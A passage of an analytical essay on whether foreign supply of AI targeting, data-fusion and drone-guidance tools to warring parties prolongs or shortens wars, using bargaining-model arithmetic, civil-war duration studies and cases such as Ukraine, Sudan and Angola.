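# How outside supply of AI to warring parties may prolong or escalate conflicts

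## What outsiders supply to warring parties, and why wars go on or end

Foreign states and companies now supply artificial intelligence to governments and armed groups at war. Some of the software finds targets in satellite pictures, some combines scattered military data on one screen, and some steers a drone through the last part of its flight. Political scientists have studied for decades how outsiders help warring parties with money, weapons and intelligence, but they have hardly begun to study AI. Any answer to whether AI makes wars longer, more brutal or wider must therefore come mostly from theory, research on other kinds of aid, and a few recent wars.

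Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, an American company that writes data-analysis software for armies and intelligence services, visited Kyiv in June 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion. *General AI* (2026), an article by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, reports that by early 2024 the Ukrainian military was using the company's software to analyse intelligence and plan operations. Palantir keeps a small team of local specialists in Kyiv who adapt the software for front-line units. Palantir benefits too. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said in May 2026 that foreign partners can train their models on data from a modern war.

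### External support, proxies and client states

Political scientists call outside help to warring parties external support. *UCDP External Support Dataset (ESD) Codebook* (Meier 2022) defines it as militarily relevant assistance that an outsider gives to a warring party with the intent of helping that party in its conflict. "Militarily relevant" means equipment, knowledge or services with a direct role in the fighting, which excludes food aid, mediation and sanctions on the enemy. The codebook belongs to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish university project whose data much of the research on war relies on. It does not count private businesses as supporters, which leaves a gap for AI. Palantir's own dealings with Kyiv, for example, would not count as external support. Because companies own much of the software at issue, any account of AI has to treat them as suppliers alongside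 states. The government or armed group they supply is the recipient.

A recipient of outside support need not be a proxy, meaning an armed group that fights with a foreign state's support and partly serves that state's aims. In *Forum*, a collective discussion among scholars of such arrangements, Karlén, Rauta and colleagues (2021) use the term "conflict delegation" for the strategy behind them. A foreign government commits resources or expertise to an armed group to hurt an adversary, and expects some influence over the group's aims and tactics in return. Idean Salehyan, one of the contributors, distinguishes this from an alliance, in which the state and the group cooperate but the state has little control over the group's agenda. In Salehyan's view, Lebanon's Hezbollah is largely Iran's creation and answers to Tehran. The Angolan rebel movement UNITA formed independently and then came to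 depend on the United States and South Africa for resources and direction.

A state that delegates fighting to a rebel group avoids casualties of its own and some of the blame, but it gives up some control. The group may have different aims, and the sponsor often cannot vet it properly beforehand or punish it afterwards. The difficulty of making a recipient with different aims act as the supplier wishes is called the principal–agent problem. Salehyan concedes that researchers can tell fairly easily whether a state sent resources, but find it much harder to tell how far the rebels took orders.

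A client state is a government that depends on a stronger state for its military power. One example is the Kabul government of the 1980s, which the Soviet Union and its partners sustained against the mujahideen. Ukraine fits the term only in part. It relies heavily on foreign arms and intelligence, but it had the capacity to build nearly five million drones in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the think tank Institute for Economics and Peace.

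Most civil wars attract external support. *The Dynamics of Competitive Intervention* (Han and Keskin, 2025) counts 187 civil war episodes between 1975 and 2017, and foreign states intervened in 145 of them, or 78 per cent. In 66 episodes, about a third, outsiders backed both the government and the rebels, which scholars call competitive intervention. Karlén and colleagues cite a lower figure, Belgin San-Akca's estimate that almost two-thirds of rebel groups active since the Second World War drew on the resources of outside states. The two figures don't really conflict, because San-Akca counted rebel groups, while Han and Keskin counted wars and included support for governments.

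Both numbers describe military aid in general, not AI specifically. The count of 145 stops in 2017, five years before Karp went to Kyiv, but the share has probably not fallen since. Meier, Karlén and colleagues (2023) found in *External support in armed conflicts* that the number of external supporters rose dramatically over the period their data cover, and that a growing share of interventions were on the government's side. Schissler, Pfeifer and colleagues (2026) found in *The internationalization of intrastate conflict* that civil wars have become more international on several measures. Researchers quoted in Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) said that states' active support for armed groups abroad had become more common.

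Conflicts between states have also become more common. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counts 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since the series began in 1946. Eight of these were between states, up from two in 2023. Russia's war against Ukraine accounted for about 62 per cent of the world's battle deaths in 2025. A share calculated from civil wars can be applied only with care to that war, or to the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026.

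### From sensor to strike

Armies call the sequence from noticing something to hitting it the kill chain. A satellite, a drone camera or a radio receiver records something. Someone works out what and where it is, checks this against other reports, decides whether to attack it and whether the law allows that, picks a weapon and gives the order. Afterwards someone assesses whether the strike worked. AI can now do part of the work at several of these steps, and a recipient may get help with only one of them.

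To analyze satellite images, engineers train a computer-vision model on pictures in which people have marked the tanks, launchers or aircraft. The model then marks the spots in new pictures that resemble those examples and gives each a score. It can also compare two pictures of the same site and flag changes. An analyst checks the marked spots instead of searching the whole picture, so the same staff can cover far more ground, but anything the model misses will probably go unnoticed.

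Information in a modern war passes through dozens of systems that often cannot exchange it quickly, and The Insider describes commanders waiting hours or even days before they can act. Battlefield data fusion software combines the feeds from these systems, matches records that seem to concern the same object (such as a radar return, a drone video and an intercepted call from one place at one time) and shows the result on a single map in close to real time. Gotham, Palantir's product for armies and intelligence agencies, also takes in bank transactions and social media and searches for links between events, objects and people.

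AI targeting software also proposes what to attack. The Maven Smart System, a Pentagon programme that runs on a Palantir platform, finds possible targets in satellite imagery and radar data, places them on the commander's live map, recommends which to strike, and ranks courses of action. An officer then decides whether to authorise the strike. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said that AI reduced to seconds processes that used to take hours and sometimes days. Vision of Humanity connects this with the 900 strikes that American forces carried out in the first twelve hours of the Iran war. The connection is plausible, but the number alone proves little, because a large air force can hit hundreds of targets on the first day from a list prepared in advance. It also doesn't show how many strikes the same force would have managed without Maven.

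How carefully officers review targets also varies. The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli army system called Lavender had flagged as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets. Officers admitted to spending about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, often checking only that the person was male. Lavender and Maven are good evidence of what AI targeting does, but they provide no evidence about foreign supply because both served armies in their own countries' wars.

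Small drones also need AI because of jamming. A pilot flies an attack drone by watching its video over a radio link, which tends to fail close to the target, where the enemy has jammers and the drone drops so low that trees and buildings block the signal. With terminal guidance, the pilot still chooses the target on the screen while the link holds. Software on board then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, so the drone can hit the target without the link.

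Drones with fuller autonomy can do without that person too. Ukraine's Saker Scout can recognise 64 categories of Russian military equipment and can strike on its own after it loses its GPS or radio signal. Russia's V2U identifies targets with no operator link once it is in the air. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission, circled together and attacked vehicles and civilians. A drone with terminal guidance can follow a tank, so it already has the camera, processor and steering it needs for fuller autonomy. It lacks the software to recognise a tank unprompted, which a recipient with decent programmers may be able to add without asking the supplier.

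The V2U also shows the limits of what counts as external support. It runs on chips from Nvidia, an American company, although American export rules forbid selling such chips to Russia. Hardware that leaks through middlemen can matter a great deal on the battlefield, but support has to be deliberate, so the leak is a failure of export control and does not make the United States a supplier of Russia.

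### Who keeps control after delivery

The same capability can reach a recipient on quite different terms, depending on who controls it afterwards.

A supplier may simply hand over a product. A drone that carries its guidance software on its own chip works wherever the recipient takes it and against whomever the recipient chooses. The supplier keeps some leverage because it can withhold spare parts, ammunition and software updates, but this takes effect slowly, since the recipient can draw on its stocks. Much the same is true of software that runs entirely on the recipient's own servers, except that the recipient can also copy it.

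A supplier that provides a service can later withdraw or restrict it. If fusion software depends on the company's servers, or a drone unit depends on a foreign satellite network for its communications, the supplier can close the account, block the service in certain areas or forbid certain uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, refused a Pentagon request to amend the terms of use for its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, even though the customer was the company's own government. This arrangement is uncomfortable for an army at war, because it reorganises its staff work around a tool that somebody in another country can turn off, and forgets how it managed before.

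Outsiders can share data or intelligence without giving the recipient any software. A foreign agency can run its own AI on its own satellite images and send only the coordinates. It cannot take back a position it has sent, but the positions of moving units go out of date within hours, so ending the sharing takes effect almost as fast as closing an account. The agency also decides what to leave out, and the recipient may never find out what that was.

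Or the supplier's own people operate the system: foreign crews fly the drones, or foreign analysts sit in the targeting cell. This gives the supplier the closest control, strike by strike. It also exposes the supplier most, because its people can die and the enemy has good reason to treat it as a participant. (Uppsala's coders count foreign drone operators in combat as troops.)

Real arrangements often combine these forms of supply. Palantir's work in Ukraine is mainly a service, but it comes with people in the country who adapt the software for the front, and there is no sharp line between adapting a targeting tool and helping to run it. In general, the principal–agent problem gets worse as the recipient needs the supplier less. A state that worries about what its recipient will do with AI therefore has a motive to offer a service or intelligence instead of a product, while the recipient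 has a motive to ask for the product because it would then depend less on the supplier.

### Why fighting goes on when a deal would cost less

Whether any of this prolongs or shortens wars depends on why wars last. Political scientists usually start with the bargaining model of war, which James Fearon set out in 1995 in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fearon began from the fact that war is wasteful, because whatever the outcome, the two sides could have agreed to it beforehand and saved the lives and money they spent fighting. So wanting the same thing does not by itself explain why two sides fight over it.

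Numbers make this clearer. Two sides, A and B, dispute something worth 100 to each of them, which could be territory, revenue or posts in a government. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 15. Then:

- A expects 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 from war, so A prefers any deal that gives it more than 45.
- B expects 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 from war, so B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 25, which means any deal that gives A less than 75.

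Any split that gives A between 45 and 75 is better for both sides than fighting. The width of this bargaining range, 30, is the sum of the two sides' costs of fighting and does not depend on which side is stronger. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would shift to between 65 and 95 but stay the same width. In this model, relative strength affects which deals are reasonable but not whether one exists.

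Deals still fail, and Fearon's explanation has two main parts. One is that the sides disagree about their chances. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 while B puts A's chance at only 0.4. A will then accept no less than 80 − 15 = 65, and B will concede at most 40 + 15 = 55, so no split satisfies both. If A believed 0.7 and B believed 0.5, A would want at least 55 and B would concede up to 65, so they could still settle. Disagreement rules out a deal when the gap between the two estimates, in points of the prize, exceeds the combined cost of fighting, which is 30 here.

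The two sides can't settle their different estimates of who will win by sharing what they know. Each gets better terms by looking stronger than it is, so neither can trust the other's claims. Each also has reason to hide its real strengths, because an enemy that knows about a new weapon can prepare for it. Battles provide some of the information that talks cannot. A side that expected to win but keeps losing ground has to revise its estimate. On this account, many wars end when fighting has brought the two estimates close enough for both sides to accept a deal.

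The other part is trust, which political scientists call the commitment problem. Both sides may agree exactly on the odds and still fight. Say the prize is a province that yields 10 a year for ten years. A's chance of winning is 0.6 today, but both sides know it will drop to 0.3 next year, when B's new weapons arrive. If A fights now, it expects 45, as before. If A makes peace, the most B can give it in the first year is that year's whole 10. After that, 90 remains, and A would expect only 0.3 × 90 − 15 = 12 from a war over it. If B then bargains as hard as it can, A gets no more than that, so peace is worth at most 22 and A fights now. B would gladly promise A 60 of the 100 for good, since the remaining 40 beats the 25 that B expects from war. But A can see that B will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger.

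This problem is acute in civil wars. A settlement usually requires the rebels to disarm, and once they have, they can do little to punish a government that breaks its word.

Fearon thought a further reason for war, that some prizes cannot be divided, was less important because the side that gets the prize can usually compensate the other side in some way. A more serious limitation is that the basic model treats each side as one person with one set of interests. A president who expects to lose office, or worse, under a peace deal may fight on even when the country would be better off settling. Foreign supporters also complicate the model. Han and Keskin argue that each supporting state forms its own judgement of the enemy's strength and honesty, and that the recipient must take those judgements into account because it relies on its supporters.

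AI from outside could affect almost any part of this calculation. It might raise the recipient's actual chance of winning, or reduce the lives and money it loses by fighting. It might also change only what one side believes about the other. If a foreign company can switch the service off, it is hard for anyone, including the army that depends on it, to estimate next year's chances. These effects may not all push in the same direction.

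### Duration, settlement and escalation

A war's duration is the time from the start of the fighting to its end. A settlement, meaning an agreement on terms that both sides accept, is only one way for a war to end. One side may win outright, or the fighting may die down with nothing signed. Support that brings its recipient a quick victory therefore shortens a war without producing a settlement, and people who argue about whether aid "helps peace" sometimes have different outcomes in mind. Han and Keskin contrast the Republic of the Congo in 1997, where foreign states backed both the president and the rebels and the war reached a decisive outcome within months, with Angola, where support from the United States, the Soviet Union, Cuba and South Africa kept the war going for decades.

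Escalation can be vertical or horizontal. In vertical escalation, a war becomes more violent or its targets widen, as when an army that had bombed only depots starts bombing power stations. Sudan's war was already in its third year when paramilitary forces took the city of El Fasher in 2025. The massacres that followed were the main reason deaths from one-sided violence, the killing of civilians by an organised force, rose more than 400 per cent worldwide in a single year, according to Uppsala University's count. The increased brutality did not make the war shorter or longer, so duration and violence need to be measured separately.

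Horizontal escalation is the spread of a war to new states and places. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) links several of the clashes between states in 2025 to a widening regional conflict that involves Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States. A supplier can also become one of the new states in a war, and a supplier whose own crews fly the drones is closer to doing so than one that only ships them.

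## The case that AI support prolongs wars

People who expect AI support to prolong wars reason mainly from the record of older kinds of aid. Foreign states have armed both sides of many civil wars since 1945, and those wars have tended to last longer than others. Proponents of this view see AI as similar aid that is cheaper and easier to hide, so they expect it to have the same effect. Their evidence on older aid is fairly strong, but they have almost none on AI and extrapolate from drones instead.

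### Rival suppliers restore the balance

The argument starts from competitive intervention, in which outsiders back both the government and the rebels. The political scientist Noel Anderson has studied it for a decade and wrote a book about it, *Wars Without End* (2025).

When one supplier gives its recipient a weapon that could decide the war, the rival supplier can restore the stalemate by sending something that cancels the advantage, even if the two kinds of support are not equal or alike. In Afghanistan in the 1980s, Soviet aircraft controlled the sky, and American officials came to fear that the mujahideen would lose. The United States sent the mujahideen Stingers, which are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. Anderson, a guest on the Irregular Warfare Podcast's *Competitive Intervention, Proxy War, and Military Assistance* (2026), pointed out that Washington limited the number of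 missiles and chose an early version that the Soviets could defeat fairly easily with countermeasures.

Anderson thinks rival suppliers typically give their recipients enough aid to prevent defeat but too little for victory. Each supplier wants its recipient to win, but fears that the other would respond to decisive aid by escalating, possibly to a direct war between the two suppliers. Once neither side has a clear advantage, morale and endurance matter more, and both sides can believe that they will outlast the enemy.

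*Killing Time* (Dylan Balch-Lindsay and Andrew Enterline, 2000) studied civil wars from 1820 to 1992 and found that the extremely long ones were those in which outsiders divided their support evenly between the sides. *Third-Party Interventions and the Duration of Intrastate Conflicts* (Patrick Regan, 2002) studied 150 conflicts from 1945 to 1999, 101 of which had outside interventions, and found that intervention tended to lengthen them. Interventions in favour of one side were associated with shorter wars than neutral interventions were.

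Researchers in this field usually estimate the hazard of a war ending, which is the chance that an ongoing war will end in the next month or year. They usually use Cox regression, which compares each war that ended with the other wars that were still going after the same length of time. From these comparisons, they estimate how much a trait, such as foreign aid to both sides, multiplies the hazard.

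Anderson estimates that competitive intervention halves a war's chance of ending in any given year. For example, if wars had a one-in-five chance of ending each year, they would last five years on average, and about 33 per cent would still be going after five years. If the chance fell to one in ten, the average would double to ten years, and 59 per cent would still be going after five. Anderson finds similar results for the Cold War and the years after it separately, and for both great and lesser powers as suppliers.

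*Competitive Intervention, Protracted Conflict, and the Global Prevalence of Civil War* (Anderson 2019) combines statistics on all civil wars fought between 1975 and 2009 with a detailed study of Angola from 1975 to 1991. It also argues that civil wars became fewer and shorter after the Cold War because rival states less often backed opposite sides. *Wars Without End* (2025) puts the share of civil wars with such competitive intervention at about 40 per cent during the Cold War and 20 per cent after 1990, according to Bethany Lacina's review of the book. The trend fits the theory, but much else changed around 1990, so I would give it less weight than the comparison between wars.

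### Aid makes fighting cheaper

Foreign aid also pays part of the bill for a war. In the bargaining model the costs of fighting are what leave room for a deal, so anything that lowers them leaves less room. Take a prize worth 100 again. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.75, B puts A's chance at 0.55, and fighting costs each side 15. Then:

- A expects 75 − 15 = 60 from war, so A accepts any deal that gives it 60 or more.
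- B expects 45 − 15 = 30 from war, so B concedes up to 70.

Any split that gives A between 60 and 70 suits both. Now suppose that foreign suppliers pay most of the expenses, and the cost to each side drops to 5:

- A expects 75 − 5 = 70 and wants at least that.
- B expects 45 − 5 = 40 and concedes at most 60.

There is no longer any deal, although neither side has changed its mind about who will win.

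Lower costs of fighting block a deal only when the sides also disagree about the odds. If both sides in the example had put A's chance of winning at 0.65, then even with costs of 5 each, A would accept 60 and B would concede 70. With the original disagreement, if a supplier had subsidised only A, A would accept no less than 70 and B, still facing costs of 15, would concede exactly 70, leaving one possible deal. Ruling out every deal takes subsidies to both sides or a larger subsidy to one, which is one reason to expect competitive intervention to be worse than one-sided help.

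Anderson adds that aid worsens the disagreement itself, because much of it travels through covert networks and neither side can work out how strong the other is at any given time. If secret deliveries make both sides more confident, their estimates of A's chance of winning might move apart to 0.80 and 0.45. Even if each side bears its full cost of 15, with no subsidy, A would then want 65 and B would concede only 60, so they could not reach a deal.

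Outside support also makes a warring side more patient, since a side that bears little of the cost of fighting this year can wait for better terms next year. In Anderson's thought experiment, a side for which war cost nothing would have no reason to settle for less than everything it wanted. Every real war has costs, but recipients of foreign weapons and money bear less of them than they otherwise would.

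The subsidy is also central to Schulhofer-Wohl's account of quagmire in *Civil Wars Worldwide, 1944-2006*, a draft chapter of the book *Quagmire in Civil War*. The chapter covers 140 civil wars in 69 countries, which lasted 7.5 years on average. Of these, 93 averaged about three years and the other 47 averaged more than sixteen. Schulhofer-Wohl counts a war as a quagmire if it lasted significantly longer than expected given features such as the terrain, the country's income and the size of its army before the fighting began. A long war in a huge, poor, mountainous country may therefore not be a quagmire, while a shorter one elsewhere may be.

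Schulhofer-Wohl's evidence for the mechanism comes from the Lebanese civil war. It links foreign support, and the belligerents' ability to switch between types of fighting, to their decisions to stay in the war. The case shows how a subsidy works in more detail than a regression can, but it covers only one country.

### Suppliers must also accept the peace

A supplier may want something from the war that its recipient does not care about, such as a naval base or a rival state bogged down in an expensive conflict. *Blocking Resolution* (Cunningham, 2010) argues that such suppliers lengthen wars because they add another party that can block a settlement, which political scientists call a veto player. They also have less reason to negotiate than the people doing the fighting, because the war hurts them less and they gain less from a settlement.

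In the example with full costs, any deal between 60 and 70 suits both sides. But if B's supplier has a base on the disputed land and would lose it under any deal that gave A more than 55, no split satisfies all three. The supplier cannot forbid B to sign, but it can offer more weapons if B fights on, and B will find that hard to refuse if it has no other source. The supplier then has, in effect, a veto, which is stronger the more the recipient needs its help.

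Cunningham tested the argument with Cox regressions on data about the goals of all interventions in civil wars since the Second World War. Interventions with an independent agenda made wars substantially longer, much more so than interventions in general. Cunningham concludes that these interventions account for the well-known finding that intervention prolongs wars. If Cunningham is right, a supplier that only wants its recipient to win, or wants peace, may not prolong a war much, and we can learn little about any particular supplier from the average effect of foreign support.

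Han and Keskin take the idea further by counting pairs of states that back opposite sides of the same war. Two suppliers on one side and three on the other make six pairs. They count pairs because most competitive interventions involve more than two outsiders: of the 66 wars in their data with support for both sides, 59 had more than one supporter per side. Their Cox regressions give these reductions in the hazard of a war ending:

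| What is added to the war | Reduction in the hazard |
|---|---|
| One more supplier, on either side | about 5 per cent |
| One more pair of opposed suppliers | about 7 per cent |
| One more opposed pair that are not long-standing rivals | about 8 per cent |
| One more opposed pair that are long-standing rivals | about 31 per cent |

Effects multiply in a Cox regression, so six ordinary pairs at 7 per cent each would lower the hazard by about 35 per cent, while two rival pairs would lower it by more than half. Han and Keskin attribute the difference to mistrust, since states with a history of hostility doubt each other's promises. They also point to cases where opposed suppliers helped to end or calm a war. Cuba and South Africa, on opposite sides in Angola, reached an accord in 1988, and Iran's pledge in March 2023 to stop arming Yemen's Houthi movement created an opportunity for diplomacy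 there.

### Long wars may attract suppliers

One objection to all these numbers is that outsiders do not choose wars at random. If they tend to enter wars that were going to be long anyway, supported wars will last longer even if the support has no effect on their length.

The simplest objection is that outsiders join wars because the wars have already dragged on, and Anderson checked for this. Lacina thinks another objection is more troublesome. Features of a war that are hard to measure, such as two well-organised movements that both claim the same capital, may make it intractable and also attract foreign states in its first months. Checking whether suppliers arrive late cannot detect this. Lacina doubts that any statistical method can remove the problem completely, and faults the book's case studies for not asking what else would have made those wars long.

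Angola and Afghanistan complicate the argument that outside support prolongs wars. Anderson's study of Angola ends in 1991 and the study of Afghanistan in 1992, by which time the superpowers had stopped arming the two sides. But fighting in Angola resumed in 1992 and lasted most of another decade, and Afghanistan's factions fought one another for years. The weapons already delivered surely helped sustain the fighting, but causes within both countries also kept the wars going.

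In *External interventions and the duration of civil wars*, a World Bank paper from 2000, Elbadawi and Sambanis tried to deal with the objection. They built a model to predict which wars outsiders will enter, then tested whether wars with a high *expected* level of intervention lasted longer, whether or not anyone had intervened. They found that these wars did last longer, and noted that earlier studies had not found this. The method removes whatever is peculiar to each supplier's actual decision, but it works only if the things that predict intervention don't affect a war's length in any other way. One of their predictors is a high number of casualties, and it's hard to believe that casualties affect a war's length only by drawing in foreigners.

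Schulhofer-Wohl addresses the objection differently, by estimating how long each war should have lasted from features that mostly predate it. This excludes anything the war itself caused, but it cannot rule out the influence of a feature that nobody measured. Han and Keskin report that their results hold when they allow for differences between countries and when they look only at shorter wars, which weakens the objection somewhat but does not eliminate it.

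The separate findings support one another to a degree. Selection alone would have to explain both why wars with rival suppliers last so much longer than wars with other opposed suppliers and why a supplier's independent aims matter so much. It could, because hostile states may well pick the most intractable wars to fight each other in, but the explanation gets more complicated with each pattern it has to cover.

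Lacina also questions Anderson's account of why suppliers hold back. If fear of a rival stops a supplier from giving its recipient victory, wars with only one outside supplier should be the shortest. In Anderson's results, however, wars with no foreign supplier are the shortest. The difference between the two groups is not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that a supplier without a rival ends wars quickly. The subsidy argument fits this result better, because cheaper fighting could lengthen a war whether or not a rival responds.

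Regan and Aydin (2005), in *Diplomacy and Other Forms of Intervention in Civil Wars*, extended earlier models of military and economic intervention by adding mediation and allowing the effect of each intervention to fade over time. They found that mediation had a large effect on how long wars were likely to last. The states that send weapons are often the same ones that press for talks, so a study that records only the weapons may misjudge how those states affected the war.

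On balance, I think aid to both sides lengthens civil wars, but the estimate that it halves the hazard of a war ending is probably too high. These data don't cover wars between states, such as Russia's war on Ukraine.

### From weapons to drones and AI

The most recent of these data sets stops in 2017, and none records AI as a kind of support. Those who extend the argument use evidence about drones. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025) report in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* that 40 states used drones in 2023, up from 16 in 2018, and 91 armed groups launched a drone attack, up from six. They argue that drones bring more outsiders into civil wars because they cost less than crewed aircraft and no pilot dies when one crashes. They also think drones keep front lines from moving, because defenders who constantly watch the ground can see an attack forming and hit it with many cheap, precise weapons.

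The spread of drones can be measured by counting. The claim that intervention lengthens wars rests on the older studies and shares their weaknesses. The remaining steps are inferences: that cheap drones lead states to join wars they would otherwise have stayed out of, and that drones cause stalemates. Schwartz and colleagues support these inferences with cases but hedge them, writing that drones have "arguably" lengthened Sudan's war.

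Some of the cases that Schwartz and colleagues discuss suggest that drones can bring quick victories. Azerbaijan used Turkish drones to destroy a billion dollars' worth of Armenian equipment in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and won quickly. Rwandan drones helped the M23 rebels capture Goma and Bukavu, two large cities in the eastern Congo, in early 2025. Schwartz and colleagues reply that this happens when the other side has few drones, weak air defences or poor tactics. That seems right, but a rival supplier may then provide what the losing side lacks and prolong a war that was about to end.

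Zaid Al-Ali, who has supported peace negotiations in the Middle East and North Africa for more than ten years, argues in *Sabotage from Afar* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that drones reduce the risks for foreign states that intervene covertly in other people's wars. Covert intervention used to require sending people, who could be captured. In 1985 Angolan forces captured a South African special forces commander, and the international condemnation made South Africa reassess its secret support networks. A wrecked drone reveals much less, and its operator may be in another country. Al-Ali argues that Turkey can therefore take part in several wars at once, including those in Libya, Syria, Somalia and Ethiopia.

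A supplier that risks so little has little reason to seek peace quickly. Mediators often say that wars become ready for settlement at a "mutual hurting stalemate", when neither side can win and both are suffering more than they can bear. Al-Ali fears a "stalemate without the hurt", in which the recipient loses fewer soldiers because drones do more of the fighting, and the foreign state behind it can stay away from the talks or attend them without admitting what it wants. Al-Ali cites Germany's mediation over Libya as an example of diplomacy that foreign powers undermined. Still, Libya's two sides signed a ceasefire in October 2020, within a year of Turkey's large-scale intervention. Al-Ali argues from cases and personal experience and does not compare deniable suppliers with open ones, so it is hard to say how much secrecy itself prolongs wars.

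Arab Center Washington DC's *How Drone Warfare Prolongs Conflicts in South-West Asia and North Africa* argues similarly, from the weaker side's point of view, that drones can halt a stronger army's offensive and let the weaker party survive until its enemy tires. One of its main examples is the 2026 war, in which Iran's stock of drones and rockets helped it withstand American strikes until the two governments signed a memorandum in June. This is good evidence that cheap drones help a weaker side hold out. But Iran builds its own drones and the war lasted less than four months, so it is poor evidence that foreign supply makes wars long.

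AI itself plays a small part in these arguments. Al-Ali writes that many drones use AI to fly autonomously and in swarms, but puts more weight on the drones' low cost, easy transfer and remote control. Wayne Eyre, a former head of Canada's armed forces who appeared with Anderson on the Irregular Warfare Podcast, expected suppliers to offer more intelligence good enough for targeting. Neither measures how AI affects a war's length, so extending the argument from drones to AI is an inference.

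AI support could plausibly prolong wars in several ways. A foreign agency that sends only coordinates puts none of its own people at risk and ships nothing that an enemy could photograph. AI targeting software is harder to see from outside than a brigade of tanks, so the two sides could easily disagree more about their chances of winning. Terminal guidance could also act as a subsidy by lowering the cost of each hit. If attack drones cost $500 each and one in five hits its target, a hit costs $2,500. If guidance raises the hit rate to one in two and adds $100 to the cost of each drone, a hit costs $1,200.

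A supplier may also benefit from the fighting. Al-Ali worries that private companies that operate drone fleets will have a financial motive to sabotage peace talks. A company that improves its models with battlefield data has a similar motive, though I know of no evidence that any such company has acted on it.

The subsidy argument has a weak point here, because the bargaining model depends on the combined cost of the war to both sides. Food, fuel and money from abroad reduce the recipient's cost and do nothing directly to the enemy's, whereas better targeting also raises the enemy's. In the example, suppose AI cuts A's cost from 15 to 5 but raises B's from 15 to 25. A then wants at least 70, and B will concede up to 80. The range has moved in A's favour but is as wide as before.

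So AI support would close the bargaining range only if it prevented more of the losses that the two sides' leaders care about than it caused. Al-Ali could reply that leaders care most about their own soldiers, whom drones spare, and that civilian deaths put much less pressure on them. In Sudan, where both armies have foreign drones, drone strikes killed more than 1,000 civilians between January and May 2026, according to the UN's human rights chief, and both armies kept fighting.

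## The case that AI support can shorten wars

The argument that aid prolongs wars is most convincing when both sides have foreign suppliers, as in Sudan. If only one side has a capable supplier, aid may shorten the war by helping the recipient win or by leading its enemy to expect defeat and settle. Better surveillance may also bring the two sides' estimates of their chances closer together, which makes a deal possible in the bargaining model. The evidence comes from studies of foreign support in general and from three wars in which suppliers provided drones, intelligence or guided bombs. AI targeting like Maven's was not decisive in any of the three.

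### When the recipient wins

Foreign aid may make one kind of ending to a war more likely and another less likely. *Third-Party Intervention and the Civil War Process* (Balch-Lindsay, Enterline and Joyce, 2008) therefore estimated the chances of a government victory, a rebel victory and a settlement separately, for civil wars from 1816 to 1997. Outside intervention shortened the time to military victory for the side it supported. Interventions on the government and rebel sides also delayed negotiated settlements.

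The net effect of support on a war's length depends on how decisive the support is. Suppose that each year a war has a 5 per cent chance of ending in a government victory, 3 per cent in a rebel victory and 4 per cent in a settlement. The total is 12 per cent, so such wars last a little over eight years on average. If support for the government doubles its chance of victory to 10 per cent and halves the chance of a settlement, the total rises to 15 per cent and the average falls below seven years. If the support halves the chance of a settlement but raises the government's chance of victory only to 6 per cent, the total falls to 11 per cent and the average rises to about nine years, even if the rebels have no outside supplier.

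Some scholars would forgo negotiated settlements to end wars sooner. Toft's *Ending Civil Wars* describes this as the "give war a chance" option, which would let the warring parties fight until one wins. Policymakers since 1945 have mostly preferred to press for negotiations.

James Fearon, whose bargaining model appeared earlier, and David Laitin think civil wars usually end because foreign support changes. *Civil war termination* (Fearon and Laitin, 2008) models a war as deadlocked until a shock, such as a foreign state joining in or pulling out, lets one side win. A war with several foreign supporters can have the same yearly odds of such a shock as a war with none, so comparing supported with unsupported wars may reveal little about how wars end.

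To test this, they used written accounts of civil wars since 1945, 119 of which had ended, and picked 30 wars at random for closer study. They counted Iraq's Kurdish and Shia revolts separately. Of the 23 sampled conflicts that had ended, expert accounts described a change in foreign support as consequential in 15. All eight wars still under way had steady foreign support that helped to sustain them. These proportions are probably too high for civil wars in general. When their research assistant coded the whole set of accounts, changes in foreign support had significantly influenced only 35 per cent of the endings.

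A supplier may also abandon a recipient that is about to lose anyway, in which case the withdrawal does not cause the war to end. Fearon and Laitin checked each war for this. Among the 23 wars that foreign support had helped to end or had sustained, they judged that in 14 the supplier had acted for reasons unrelated to the fighting. The Soviet Union, for example, cut its aid to Ethiopia in 1989 because its whole foreign policy was changing. The cut severely weakened Ethiopia's army, and rebels took the capital in 1991.

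But the study is a better argument for stopping supply than for starting it. In nine of the 15 endings, one or both sides lost foreign help or never received help they had expected. Only five followed new or greater support. In the remaining case, Morocco's war against the Polisario independence movement, the government gained support and the rebels lost it. A supplier can also threaten to cut off support to force its own recipient into talks, as Washington did with Ukraine in 2025.

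### When the weaker side settles

In the simple bargaining model, a shift in power moves the bargaining range without widening it, so the model doesn't explain why the shift should produce a deal. Fearon and Laitin's model offers an explanation. In it, both sides are afraid to share power, because whoever loses out when the arrangement breaks down may be jailed or killed. Continued fighting harms both sides but postpones that danger. In a deadlocked war it may do so for many years, which can make fighting on worthwhile. If one side is likely to win soon, fighting postpones the danger only briefly, and even a risky deal looks better.

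Such a deal may not last. Fearon and Laitin call these attempts at power-sharing cynical because each side hopes to gain control of the whole government more easily than by fighting, for instance by winning a UN-sponsored election. They cite Angola and Cambodia.

Timing also matters. A shift in power that has already happened may persuade the weaker side to accept a settlement, but a shift that everybody expects next year gives the side that will lose power a reason to fight harder now, as in the earlier example of the province. A supplier that promises AI targeting months before the system works may therefore provoke the offensive it hoped to prevent.

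### When both sides see the same war

Recall the case in which foreign suppliers had cut each side's cost of fighting to 5. A put its chance of winning at 0.75 and B put A's chance at 0.55, and they could not reach a deal. Now suppose that satellites, drones and software that analyses their pictures give both sides a better view of the front. Costs stay at 5 each, but A now puts its chance at 0.68 and B puts it at 0.62. Then:

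- A expects 68 − 5 = 63 from war, so A accepts any deal that gives it 63 or more.
- B expects 38 − 5 = 33 from war, so B concedes up to 67.

Both sides would accept any split that gives A between 63 and 67. The subsidy still lowers their costs, but their disagreement has shrunk from 20 points to 6, less than their combined cost of 10.

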